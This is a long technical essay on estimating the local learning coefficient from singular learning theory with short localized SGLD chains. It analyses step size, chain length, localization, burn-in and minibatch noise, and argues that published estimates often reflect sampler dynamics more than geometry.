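# Do short localized SGLD chains measure the local learning coefficient or their own dynamics?

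## What is the local learning coefficient, and how are Langevin chains used to estimate it?

The local learning coefficient describes the shape of a loss function around a minimum. It measures how fast the volume of nearby parameters with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A parameter count overstates the complexity of these models, so the theory's formulas use the learning coefficient instead.

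For most networks nobody can compute the coefficient exactly, so researchers estimate it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023 preprint, published at AISTATS in 2025) describes the usual method, which starts at the trained parameters, takes some hundreds or thousands of noisy gradient steps, and records how far the loss rises on average. Researchers in developmental interpretability, an AI safety agenda that studies how structure forms inside a network during training, use these estimates to locate changes in a model as it learns. However, the average loss along so short a walk may mostly reflect the settings of the walk rather than the geometry in the definition.

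### Volume near a minimum

Write w for the vector of a network's d parameters. The training loss L_n(w) is the average loss over n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the value that this average approaches with unlimited data. The theory takes the loss to be a negative log-likelihood, which covers cross-entropy and squared error. Now take a local minimum w* of L and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε goes to zero,

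V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m, at least 1, is its multiplicity. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ counts the extra bits needed to pin down a parameter to half the previous tolerance.

The loss u² + v² is an ordinary quadratic bowl. The points where the loss is within ε of its minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. In d dimensions, any quadratic bowl gives λ = d/2, however steep it is, because curvature changes only the constant c.

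The loss u²v⁴ behaves quite differently. It is zero along both axes, and inside the square where u and v run from −1 to 1 the low-loss region is a cross with the origin at its centre. Integrating gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 at the origin. At ε = 0.0001 the disc of the first example has an area of about 0.0003, and the cross still covers 0.76 of the square's 4 units. (The second term does matter at moderate tolerances. At ε = 0.01 the slope of log V against log ε is 0.20, not 0.25.)

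The coefficient is local in that it can differ between two points of zero loss, even when a path of zero loss joins them. The point u = 0, v = 1/2 lies in the same zero-loss valley as the origin. In a small ball around this point, the loss rises like u² and is flat along v, so λ = 1/2, which differs from the coefficient at the origin.

The multiplicity m exceeds 1 when several directions tie for the smallest exponent. For u²v² the area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In general, by a theorem of Hironaka, a change of coordinates can turn the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d), with a volume element weighted by powers h₁, …, h_d. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of directions that attain it. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) works through the example (ab + c)²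 + a²b⁴, from a tiny neural network with three parameters. Its coefficient is 3/4, half of the 3/2 for a quadratic minimum.

Because λ is defined by a limit as ε → 0, it stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of parameters, which stretches volumes by bounded factors and so changes only c. Lau and colleagues point out that V(ε) at a fixed ε is not invariant in this way, so a measurement at finite tolerance can depend on the parametrization.

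### Why sampling recovers the exponent

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is infeasible. Instead, one can draw parameters at random from a distribution that favours low loss, with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), and average their losses. Larger values of nβ, the inverse temperature, concentrate the draws at lower loss.

Take a single direction u along which the loss rises as a·u^(2k). Rescaling u shows that the normalising integral Z = ∫ exp(−nβ·a·u^(2k)) du equals a constant times (nβ)^(−1/(2k)). The mean loss is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to nβ, which is 1/(2k·nβ). Hence

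nβ × (mean excess loss) = 1/(2k),

exactly, for every nβ and every coefficient a. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, a sextic one 1/6. If the loss is a sum of such terms in separate coordinates, the contributions add, and d quadratic directions give d/2. A perfectly flat direction of finite length contributes nothing.

An argument using the volume also covers products such as u²v⁴, which do not add up this way. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the excess loss s of a random draw has density proportional to s^(λ−1)·exp(−nβs). This is a gamma distribution, and nβ times its mean is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ. Watanabe's proof ends with the same ratio of gamma functions. The draws have an excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so the choice of nβ sets the tolerance at which the average probes the volume. When the multiplicity is above 1, the logarithm in V(ε) shifts the result away from λ even at low temperature.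 For u²v² at nβ = 10,000, Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, finds a target visibly below the limiting value of 1/2.

One obstacle remains before any of this applies to data. The coefficient belongs to L, and only L_n is available. Near the minimum the two excess losses differ by a random amount of order √((L − L(w*))/n). At the excess loss where the draws sit, roughly 1/nβ, multiplying that noise by nβ leaves a term of order √β. So β has to shrink to suppress the noise, and nβ has to grow to reach small tolerances. Watanabe's theorem (published in its journal form in 2013) does both by setting β = β₀/log n, with natural logarithms and a constant β₀. In rearranged form it states

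nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w₀)) = λ + U_n · √(λβ₀ / (2 log n)) + a remainder of order 1/log n,

where w₀ minimises L, E averages over the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n) times a prior, and U_n is a random variable with mean zero. The parameters must range over a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. The loss must be analytic. The theorem also needs "relatively finite variance": the mean square of the per-example loss difference from the optimum may not exceed a fixed multiple of its mean. That last condition holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. For real data, Lau and colleagues concede, it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

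The log n makes the average loss match the Bayesian free energy, which Watanabe wanted to approximate for comparing models, but estimating λ doesn't require it. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to reinforcement learning and recover λ for any β that goes to zero while nβ goes to infinity.

Other estimators do not need the reference value L_n(w₀). Watanabe shows that the difference between the average total losses nL_n at two temperatures, divided by the difference in 1/β, converges to λ. Because the variance of a gamma distribution depends on the same exponent, (nβ)² times the variance of L_n also converges to λ. Cai uses this variance estimator, which comes from earlier work by Imai. It is more sensitive to minibatch noise. At one checkpoint in Cai's small image classifiers, evaluation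 noise made up 77.5% of the raw estimate.

### From the theorem to a chain of gradient steps

Restricting the theorem to a ball around w* gives a local coefficient in principle. Lau and colleagues make three replacements to get an estimator that can run on a large network.

They first swap the hard ball for a Gaussian penalty, because confining a sampler to a ball is awkward. The target density becomes proportional to

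exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

the localized posterior, in which γ sets how strongly the penalty holds the draws near w*. Next they swap the exact average over this density for an average along a chain of Langevin steps, each a gradient step plus Gaussian noise. Finally they compute both gradient and loss on a random minibatch instead of the full dataset. The result is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced for Bayesian inference on large datasets. From here on m stands for the number of examples in a minibatch, as is usual, and L_m for the average loss on it. One step is

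w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/2)·[ nβ·∇L_m(w_t) + γ·(w_t − w*) ] + √η·ξ_t,

where η is the step size and ξ_t is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The chain starts at w* and runs for T steps. The first B of them are burn-in, which the user discards. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [ (average of L_m(w_t) over the T − B retained steps) − L_n(w*) ].

If the estimate reuses the minibatch loss already computed for the gradient, it takes about as much compute as T steps of ordinary training. Elliott and colleagues observe that n and β enter only through their product, so nβ is a single setting. Papers differ on the step-size convention. Cai writes the drift with η and the noise with √(2η), so a step size there corresponds to twice that number here.

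The settings vary widely. The table compares those Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks (stacked matrices without nonlinearities) and for their main image-network runs with those in the DevInterp quick-start example. DevInterp is the software library that the research group Timaeus maintains for this work. For the runs of Lau and colleagues, nβ follows from their rule β = 1/log n.

| Setting | Deep linear networks | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | DevInterp example |
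|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 2×10⁻⁸ to 5×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Chain length T | 10,000 to 50,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 200 draws, 4 chains |
| Burn-in B | 90% of the chain | 90% of the chain | library default |
| Localization γ | 1 | 1 | library default |
| Inverse temperature nβ | about 8,700 to 72,000 | about 4,600 | 30 |
| Batch size m | 500 | 2,048 | library default |
| Sampling time η·T | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.0006 | 0.2, at one step per draw |

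Watanabe's rule would assign an inverse temperature of 30 to a dataset of about 150 examples. That value is far from the limit in which nβ goes to infinity, though using it need not be a mistake, since a user may want to probe a coarse scale.

### What the replacements give up

The first assumption that fails in practice is infinite data. The error terms in Watanabe's theorem shrink only as log n grows, and log n is only about 14 for a million examples. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, also writes the remainder in the expected total loss as a constant-order term, which becomes an error of order 1/log n in λ. The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, so it doesn't bound the error for a particular network at a particular nβ.

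Replacing the ball with a Gaussian penalty removes compact support. With neither a boundary nor a penalty, the integral of exp(−nβu²v⁴) over the plane is infinite, so there is no distribution to sample from. The Gaussian penalty makes the integral finite, but its density is positive everywhere. If γ stays fixed while nβ grows, the loss term eventually outweighs the penalty, and Elliott and colleagues note that the limit is then the same whatever the width of the Gaussian. For a chain centred on the point u = 0, v = 1/2 of the earlier example, a small ball would give 1/2, but the Gaussian version tends to 1/4 because the more degenerate points nearby dominate. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) exclude this case from their formal definition of the estimator by requiring that no equally good point in the neighbourhood be more degenerate than w*. They acknowledge that the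 Gaussian they use in practice departs from the theory. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the Gaussian version yields the local coefficient, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. Making γ very large does not solve the problem, because the penalty then swamps the gradient of the loss.

The theorem's reference point is a minimum of the population loss, but in practice w* is the point where training stopped. Watanabe warns against substituting the minimum of the training loss in singular models, because the gap between the two reference values can be much larger than in regular models. Lau and colleagues make this substitution, acknowledge that it uses the data twice, and see no harm from it in deep linear networks. A checkpoint from the middle of training is a worse problem because it may not be near any minimum. Cai works out the extreme case of a pure slope with gradient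 g and no curvature. In the present notation, the estimator's exact value there is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is negative and depends only on the slope and the settings nβ and γ. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) takes negative estimates as proof that w* was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a chain can move into a region of lower loss even from a genuine local minimum.

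Using a Langevin chain to estimate the theorem's averages also assumes that the chain has reached equilibrium. The chain samples from the theorem's distribution only after running long enough. It starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so the loss has to rise first. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

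Chains for the learning coefficient use a constant step size throughout, so even an infinitely long chain would only approximately sample the localized posterior. Welling and Teh prescribe step sizes that shrink towards zero, so that the error from taking discrete steps vanishes and the injected noise comes to dominate the minibatch noise. The ratio of minibatch noise variance to injected noise variance is η(nβ)²/(4m) times the variance of a single example's gradient, so it shrinks only in proportion to η. Welling and Teh allow a constant step once it is small enough. Elliott and colleagues list the size of the bias from using a constant step as an open problem. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) accept that using minibatches removes the method's formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. On a small network with two hidden layers, they found that the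 method agreed closely with a full-gradient sampler that corrects its own step errors.

Convergence theory is of little help for degenerate minima. Standard guarantees assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. When the gradient grows faster than linearly, the discretised chain can diverge. Yet short chains give estimates close to the exact coefficients on these networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say that existing theory does not explain this success.

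## What distribution does a short chain sample from?

The term "local learning coefficient" is used for three different numbers. The first is λ, the exponent in the volume law. The second is the finite-scale average, the value the estimator would take if its draws came exactly from the localized posterior at the chosen nβ and γ. The third is the finite-chain average, the value the estimator takes when its draws come from a chain of a particular step size and length. For a large network, only the finite-chain average is available.

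Cai draws this distinction for an estimator based on the variance of the loss, but it also applies to the usual estimator, which is based on the mean loss. The finite-chain average approaches the finite-scale average if the chain mixes (runs long enough that its starting point no longer matters), the number of retained steps grows, and the error from taking discrete steps vanishes. The finite-scale average approaches λ if the starting point w* is a true local minimum, the draws stay concentrated in the intended region as nβ goes to infinity, and the other low-temperature assumptions of singular learning theory hold.

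A made-up example gives a sense of how large the gaps can be. Suppose a loss has 200 quadratic directions, along each of which it rises as ½hu². The curvature h is 10 in half of them and 0.01 in the rest. Every quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = 100. For the finite-scale average there is a closed formula, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write in terms of the Fisher information. In the present notation, a direction of curvature h contributes

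½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the total is 98.4. A chain run for 4,000 steps of size 5×10⁻⁵, with the first 2,500 discarded, has an expected estimate of 52.4. The localizing term and the finite temperature lower the estimate by less than 2%, while the short run lowers it by almost half.

### How far the chain gets

When the steps are small, and leaving minibatch noise aside, SGLD follows a continuous diffusion:

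dw = −½ [ nβ·∇L_n(w) + γ·(w − w*) ] ds + dB,

where B is Brownian motion and s is the sampling time. A chain of T steps of size η covers a sampling time of ηT. Along a quadratic direction the pull towards w* has strength (nβh + γ)/2, so the chain forgets its starting point there after a time of about 2/(nβh + γ). In a stiff direction the loss term dominates and this is close to 2/(nβh). In a flat direction only the localizing term pulls back, and it needs a time of about 2/γ to have much effect. Until then the coordinate wanders freely, with a standard deviation of √s.

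The settings in the example come from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They estimated the coefficient for transformers with 2.65 million parameters, which learned to fit a linear regression from examples in the input. Their appendix lists η = 5×10⁻⁵, γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, with eight chains of 4,000 steps each, the first 2,500 being burn-in. The sampling time is therefore 0.2, and a free coordinate spreads by about √0.2 = 0.45. If the chain ran to equilibrium, the localizing term would hold a free coordinate to a standard deviation of 1/√γ = 10. But it acts on a time scale of 2/γ = 200, which is four million steps. Over the whole run its accumulated pull, ηγT/2, is 0.001, so it shrinks a displacement by about a tenth of one percent. (The update rule as Carroll and colleagues print it has an extra factor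 of ½ on γ, which would make the pull 0.0005.)

So the chain stays near its starting point almost entirely because it is short, and γ has very little effect. For the equilibrium distribution to have a spread of 0.45, γ would have to be 5, which is 500 times the published value. Raising γ tenfold to 0.1 would reduce the variance of a free coordinate by about 1%, while doubling the number of steps would double that variance. If the estimate hardly changes when a user varies γ in this regime, that shows only that γ has almost no effect on the chain.

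This occurs in more than one paper. The table gives the same comparison for the runs by Lau and colleagues described earlier and for those by Elliott and colleagues, who used η = 10⁻⁶, γ = 200 and 6,000 steps.

| Runs | Sampling time ηT | Free spread √(ηT) | Equilibrium radius 1/√γ | Accumulated pull ηγT/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, transformers | 0.2 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 0.0005 to 0.0006 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0003 |
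| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 1 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
| Elliott and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

The localizing term noticeably confines the chain only in the last row, where a free coordinate ends with a standard deviation of about 0.06, more than four fifths of the equilibrium value. At the other extreme, Ji and colleagues calculate an accumulated pull of 2.4×10⁻⁵ for their sweep over a language model.

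The same time scales explain the missing half in the example. The directions with curvature 10 relax in a time of 0.007, or about 130 steps. The directions with curvature 0.01 need a time of 6.5, or about 130,000 steps. After 4,000 steps, the loss has barely affected the chain along these flatter directions, and each contributes about 0.02 instead of its equilibrium value of 0.48.

A short chain does not sample from any single distribution. Each retained step is a draw from the diffusion's distribution at that step, and this distribution keeps widening. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, the variance of a free coordinate grows from 0.125 at the end of burn-in to 0.2 at the end of the run, and the estimate averages over everything in between. Squared distances add across coordinates, so if all 2.65 million coordinates were free, the chain would be about 575 from w* at the end of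 burn-in and about 730 away at the end of the run, with very little variation between runs. Stiff directions lower both distances. The draws lie on an expanding shell, and the chain doesn't return to where it was.

### What a level loss trace shows

It is tempting to call a chain like this quasi-stationary, since the loss along it settles down. The term has an exact meaning in probability theory. Take a region S and a random process X, and let τ be the first time X leaves S. A probability distribution ν on S is a quasi-stationary distribution if, for a process started from ν,

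P( X_t is in A, given that τ > t ) = ν(A)

for every time t > 0 and every part A of S. In words, if the process starts from ν and has not yet left the region, its position still has the distribution ν. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) gives this definition for Langevin diffusions. On a bounded region, the distribution exists and is unique, and the law of a process that has stayed inside converges to it. *Sharp asymptotics of the first exit point density* (2017) calls a region metastable when this convergence is much quicker than exit. A process that enters such a region and stays there long enough, as *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) puts it, then has a law close to the quasi-stationary one.

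The quasi-stationary distribution differs from the ordinary stationary distribution cut off at the edge of the region. For example, on the interval from −R to R in a flat direction, the cut-off stationary distribution is uniform, but the quasi-stationary density at position u is proportional to cos(πu/(2R)), which falls to zero at the ends because paths near an end soon leave. Solving the diffusion equation shows that convergence to the quasi-stationary distribution is, in general, only three times as fast as exit, so the flat interval isn't metastable. To be metastable, a region needs something to hold the process in, such as a barrier of high loss.

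With a localizing term, this conditioning is unnecessary, because the continuous diffusion has a true stationary distribution over the whole parameter space, the localized posterior. The strict notion of quasi-stationarity still applies to a chain trapped in one basin while a better one lies beyond a barrier, but not to a chain spreading along the floor of a flat valley, which has no barrier. For most short SGLD chains, "quasi-stationary" can only have the weaker meaning that the loss has levelled off while the chain is still spreading along the slow directions.

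The loss levels off early because the slow directions hardly affect it. In the 200-direction example, the expected estimate rises from 51.8 to 52.9 between the end of burn-in and the end of the run. The estimate would look flat against minibatch noise, even though its equilibrium value is 98.4.

Besides inspecting their chains visually, Carroll and colleagues computed the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the mean of the first tenth of the retained trajectory with the mean of the last half, relative to the sampling noise. By convention, values between −2 and 2 are acceptable, and most of their chains fell well outside that range. They judged the test oversensitive to tiny trends and disregarded it, relying instead on the percentage difference between the same two means. That difference was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The example would score about 1.4% on excess loss,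 and less on raw loss, so it would pass at the 2% level even though its estimate is barely over half its equilibrium value.

Their argument is reasonable evidence that another thousand steps wouldn't change the estimate much. It doesn't show that the chain has reached the localized posterior, because directions that have not relaxed produce a small, steady upward trend. They also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is weak evidence here because all eight chains start at w* and spread at the same rate, so they can agree long before any has converged.

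They also looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. The example has such a plateau too. Chains of 1,500 steps, the length of their calibration runs, would give 50.2 at a step size of 2.5×10⁻⁵ and 51.5 at 10⁻⁴. Such a plateau shows that the fast directions have relaxed and the slow ones do not yet contribute noticeably to the estimate.

Some chains end before the loss levels off. Ji and colleagues compared the two halves of their 60 retained draws and found that the mean loss was still rising in 90.5% of 20,654 combinations of model component and training checkpoint. They therefore describe their results as a finite-horizon response, not an equilibrium measurement. Inspecting loss traces is still the main test in some recent work, including *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), which uses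 chains with 1,800 burn-in steps and 200 retained draws.

### Why convergence theorems do not help

One might hope for a theorem that bounds how far a chain can be from its target. The standard ones, as noted earlier, do not cover deep linear networks with more than one layer, and Hitchcock and Hoogland identify two conditions that rule these networks out. Many of the theorems require a global Lipschitz condition: the gradient of the log density may change between any two points by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Others require a function V with bounded second derivatives such that

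‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇log π(w)‖² ≤ C·V(w)

for some constant C and all w, where π is the target density. Since V can grow at most quadratically, the gradient can grow at most linearly. For a linear network with N layers the gradient has degree 2N − 1, so both conditions fail unless N = 1. The localizing term is no remedy, because it adds only a linear piece to the gradient.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite divergence theorems for the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, the full-gradient version of SGLD. For example, with the loss u⁴, and ignoring noise and the small localizing term, one step multiplies u by 1 − 2ηnβu². If |u| exceeds 1/√(ηnβ), the step overshoots the minimum and lands further out on the other side, and the next overshoot is larger still. The exact diffusion doesn't diverge this way, because the steep gradient always pulls u back toward the minimum.

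These theorems concern different kinds of divergence. In *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) treat the drift −x³, which corresponds to a quartic loss. They prove that the expected size of the discretised process at a fixed time goes to infinity as the steps shrink. This happens because, in extremely rare events, the path grows doubly exponentially, fast enough to outweigh their tiny probability. Individual paths still converge to the true ones over a finite time. They contrast this with an earlier result of Mattingly, Stuart and Higham for a fixed step size and unlimited time, where the path itself escapes with positive probability, growing at least as fast as 2^t after t steps.

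For a short chain, the danger of overshooting may be negligible. With the η and nβ that Carroll and colleagues used, overshooting on the loss u⁴ begins at |u| = 26, while the equilibrium spread is about 0.25. The target density at 26 is smaller than at the centre by a factor of e to the power of 13 million. Real networks can have much steeper directions, where the threshold is closer to the centre. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks, a significant fraction of SGLD runs broke down numerically at the same step sizes where the average error was near zero.

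*Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) later proved that averages over simulated paths can converge to the right value even when the expectation of the scheme diverges, in effect because the simulation never encounters the events that cause the divergence. But the theorem requires a one-sided Lipschitz drift, which for a Langevin diffusion means that the curvature of the loss has a lower bound. Even a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer violates this condition. For the loss (ab − 1)², the second derivative at a = b = t, along the direction in which a grows and b shrinks equally, is 2 − 2t², which has no lower bound as t grows.

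Better theorems might close this gap, but we could still learn little about the runs in the table from a guarantee of eventual convergence. Such a guarantee would describe the chain only after the slow directions had relaxed, which for Carroll and colleagues' flat directions takes a sampling time of hundreds rather than 0.2.

### The effective support

Hitchcock and Hoogland reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They note that convergence might be provable on a compact parameter space, but that such a proof wouldn't explain their own results, because the Gaussian localizing term leaves the space unbounded. They identify what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice, as a central open issue in explaining why these samplers work.

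For a quadratic loss, the width the chain covers along each direction is roughly the smallest of three lengths: 1/√(nβh), set by the loss; 1/√γ, set by the localizing term; and √(ηT), set by the sampling time. In most of the published settings above, the sampling time sets the width covered in every flat direction. There is no such formula for a degenerate loss, because the curvature in one direction can depend on the position in another, so the region the chain has already reached affects where it can go next.

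The region a chain explores matters because λ can differ between nearby points. For the loss u²v⁴, it differs between (u, v) = (0, 1/2) and the more degenerate origin. A chain that starts at the first point and spreads by 0.45 along v will often get near the origin. A chain run for a tenth as long spreads by 0.14 and will rarely get there. The two chains can have the same nβ and γ, and so the same localized posterior, but still explore parts of the valley with different values of λ.

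## How do step size and chain length enter the estimate when the loss is simple?

For a quadratic loss, the average behaviour of an SGLD chain can be calculated exactly. In coordinates u_i along the principal axes of the loss, the excess loss is the sum of ½h_i·u_i² over the directions i. Each coordinate then moves independently, so the expected estimate is the sum of the contributions from each direction.

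### One direction at a time

Start the chain at the minimum and use full gradients for now. With a_i = nβh_i + γ, the step in direction i becomes

u_{t+1} = (1 − ηa_i/2)·u_t + √η·ξ_t.

The mean of u stays at zero. Squaring both sides and averaging shows that each step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηa_i/2)² and then adds η. For small steps, the variance v therefore obeys dv/ds = 1 − a_i·v in sampling time s = ηt, and so v(s) = (1 − exp(−a_i·s))/a_i. The mean excess loss is ½h_i·v. Multiplying it by nβ gives the contribution of direction i to the estimate:

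½ · (nβh_i/a_i) · (1 − exp(−a_i·s)).

The product of the first two factors is the finite-scale average given earlier, and the last factor is the fraction of that average that the chain has reached by time s.

When a_i·s is small, the contribution is about ½·nβh_i·s, and γ drops out. When a_i·s is large, only the finite-scale average remains, and s drops out. One expression covers both cases:

½ · nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ + 1/s).

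The exact contribution is always between 1 and 1.3 times this expression. So at the end of a run, 1/(ηT) acts as a second localizing strength, added to γ. A direction contributes close to its full ½ only if nβh_i is well above both γ and 1/(ηT).

In published settings, either the explicit localization γ or the implicit localization 1/(ηT) can be larger. The appendix of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists five experiments, three of which address the same research question with γ = 1 and 2,000 steps. Two of these use a step size of 10⁻³, which makes 1/(ηT) equal to 0.5, and the third uses 10⁻⁵, which makes it 50. On a quadratic loss, the third chain's total localization would be about 34 times as strong as that of the other two, although γ is the same. For single attention heads, Ji and colleagues use γ = 0.012 and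 a sampling time of 0.004, so the implicit strength is 250, about 20,000 times the explicit one.

If the run is so short that no direction has relaxed, the estimate is close to ½·nβ·ηT·Σh_i. This is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) multiplied by sampler settings, not a count of anything. For a fixed number of steps, it goes to zero as η does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a chain with too small a step may freeze and return an estimate near zero.

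### Averaging along the chain

An actual estimate averages over the retained part of the run, from sampling time s_B at the end of burn-in to s_T at the end of the chain. Integrating the last factor over this window replaces it with

1 − [exp(−a_i·s_B) − exp(−a_i·s_T)] / [a_i·(s_T − s_B)].

For a direction that has barely begun to relax, the average contribution is a_i times the midpoint of the averaging window. Averaging without burn-in therefore gives half the contribution at the last step, while a 90% burn-in gives only 5% less than that final value. Burn-in thus affects the size of the estimate even when the chain is far from equilibrium.

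The formula also limits how much the estimate can depend on which steps are averaged. Each contribution starts at zero and rises more and more slowly, so for a chain of 160 steps, the average over the last 60 can be at most about 1.6 times the average over all 160. Ji and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.89 for single heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs), among values large enough to compare. The loss along those chains therefore rose faster than a quadratic loss could if the chain started at its minimum.

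### The count at equilibrium

In the long-time limit, the estimate is half the effective number of parameters, a quantity from Bayesian statistics that long predates this way of sampling neural networks. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay fits a network with a weight-decay penalty of strength α and defines this number as the sum of λ_a/(λ_a + α), where λ_a is an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the data term, not a learning coefficient. In the notation used here, λ_a is nβh_i and α is γ. Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the data, rather than the prior, determine one parameter.

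In *Bayesian interpolation*, MacKay calls the same sum the number of good parameter measurements and uses it to set the strength of the prior, α, from the data. At the most probable α, the penalty term 2αE_W of the fitted weights equals this number. In a learning-coefficient estimate, the user chooses γ, but on a short run its value is effectively set by the sampling time. The chain then counts the directions that the data determine more tightly than a Gaussian of width √(ηT) would.

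If the curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold cut in γ adds the same number of directions to this count, so the estimate rises linearly as log γ falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for one trained model, at each of several step sizes. The paper explains it by a parameter volume that grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localized. A broad spectrum of ordinary quadratic directions would also produce such a line, which would flatten once γ fell below 1/(ηT). The paper's advice to compare estimates only when the sampler settings are the same holds under either explanation.

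### What a finite step adds

So far the steps have been infinitely small. With a finite η, setting the variance equal before and after a step gives

v = 1 / [a_i·(1 − ηa_i/4)].

The step size thus multiplies the stationary variance by 1/(1 − ηa_i/4). At ηa_i = 0.4 this adds 11%, at 2 it doubles the variance, and at 4 the variance is infinite. Above 4 every step overshoots by more than the last, and the chain diverges. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) solves the same recursion for a Gaussian model and gives a stricter stability condition, equivalent to ηa_i of at most 2. Between 2 and 4, however, the coordinate only flips sign from step to step, and its variance stays finite.

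Cai checked the factor by simulation on the loss u², for which λ = ½. At ηa_i = 0.2, the predicted estimate is 0.526, and the simulated chains gave 0.528 ± 0.006. At ηa_i = 0.4, the prediction is 0.556, and the chains gave 0.555 ± 0.004. The factor is squared in an estimator based on the variance of the loss, so that estimator should return 0.617 at ηa_i = 0.4.

For a quadratic loss at equilibrium, the constant-step bias that Elliott and colleagues leave as an open problem is, to first order in η,

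η·nβ·Σh_i / 8.

The stiffest directions dominate this sum and also limit the step size. With the DevInterp quick-start settings of η = 10⁻³ and nβ = 30, any direction with a curvature above about 133 makes the chain diverge. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) points out that the widest directions mix slowly because the narrowest one limits the step size. A chain needs about 1/(ηa_min) steps to relax its slowest direction, where a_min is the smallest of the a_i. Because η must stay below 4/a_max, where a_max is the largest, this is more than a_max/(4a_min) steps. The paper suggests rescaling the parameters so that the widths are roughly equal. In a learning-coefficient estimate, this would also change the localizing term unless the user rescaled γ separately for each direction.

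### What minibatches add

Minibatch noise adds to the injected noise, in the ratio given earlier. With σ_i² for the variance of a single example's gradient along direction i, it multiplies the variance of the coordinate by

1 + η(nβ)²σ_i²/(4m).

This factor applies at every stage of the run, not only at equilibrium. It is exact in the Gaussian model of Vollmer and colleagues, where each example's loss has the same curvature and only the centre differs. In a network the gradient noise changes with position, so the factor is approximate. (If the batches are drawn without replacement, it is slightly smaller.)

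The ratio nβ/m mainly determines which of the two errors is larger. If the model matches the distribution of the data, the variance of the per-example gradient equals the curvature, σ_i² = h_i. The minibatch factor is then 1 + (nβ/m)·(ηnβh_i/4), and its excess over 1 is nβ/m times that of the step-size factor. At the ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues, with nβ about 4,600 and batches of 2,048, the minibatch excess is a little over twice the step-size excess. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has smaller gradients on each example, so its minibatch excess would be smaller relative to its step-size excess.

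A common choice is to make η inversely proportional to nβ, so that ηa_i stays fixed as nβ grows. This controls the step-size error but not the minibatch error, which then grows in proportion to nβ/m. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) proves the corresponding result at β = 1. With N examples and a constant step proportional to 1/N, the posterior variance shrinks as 1/N, but SGLD's spread doesn't shrink. The full-gradient chain still concentrates at the right rate.

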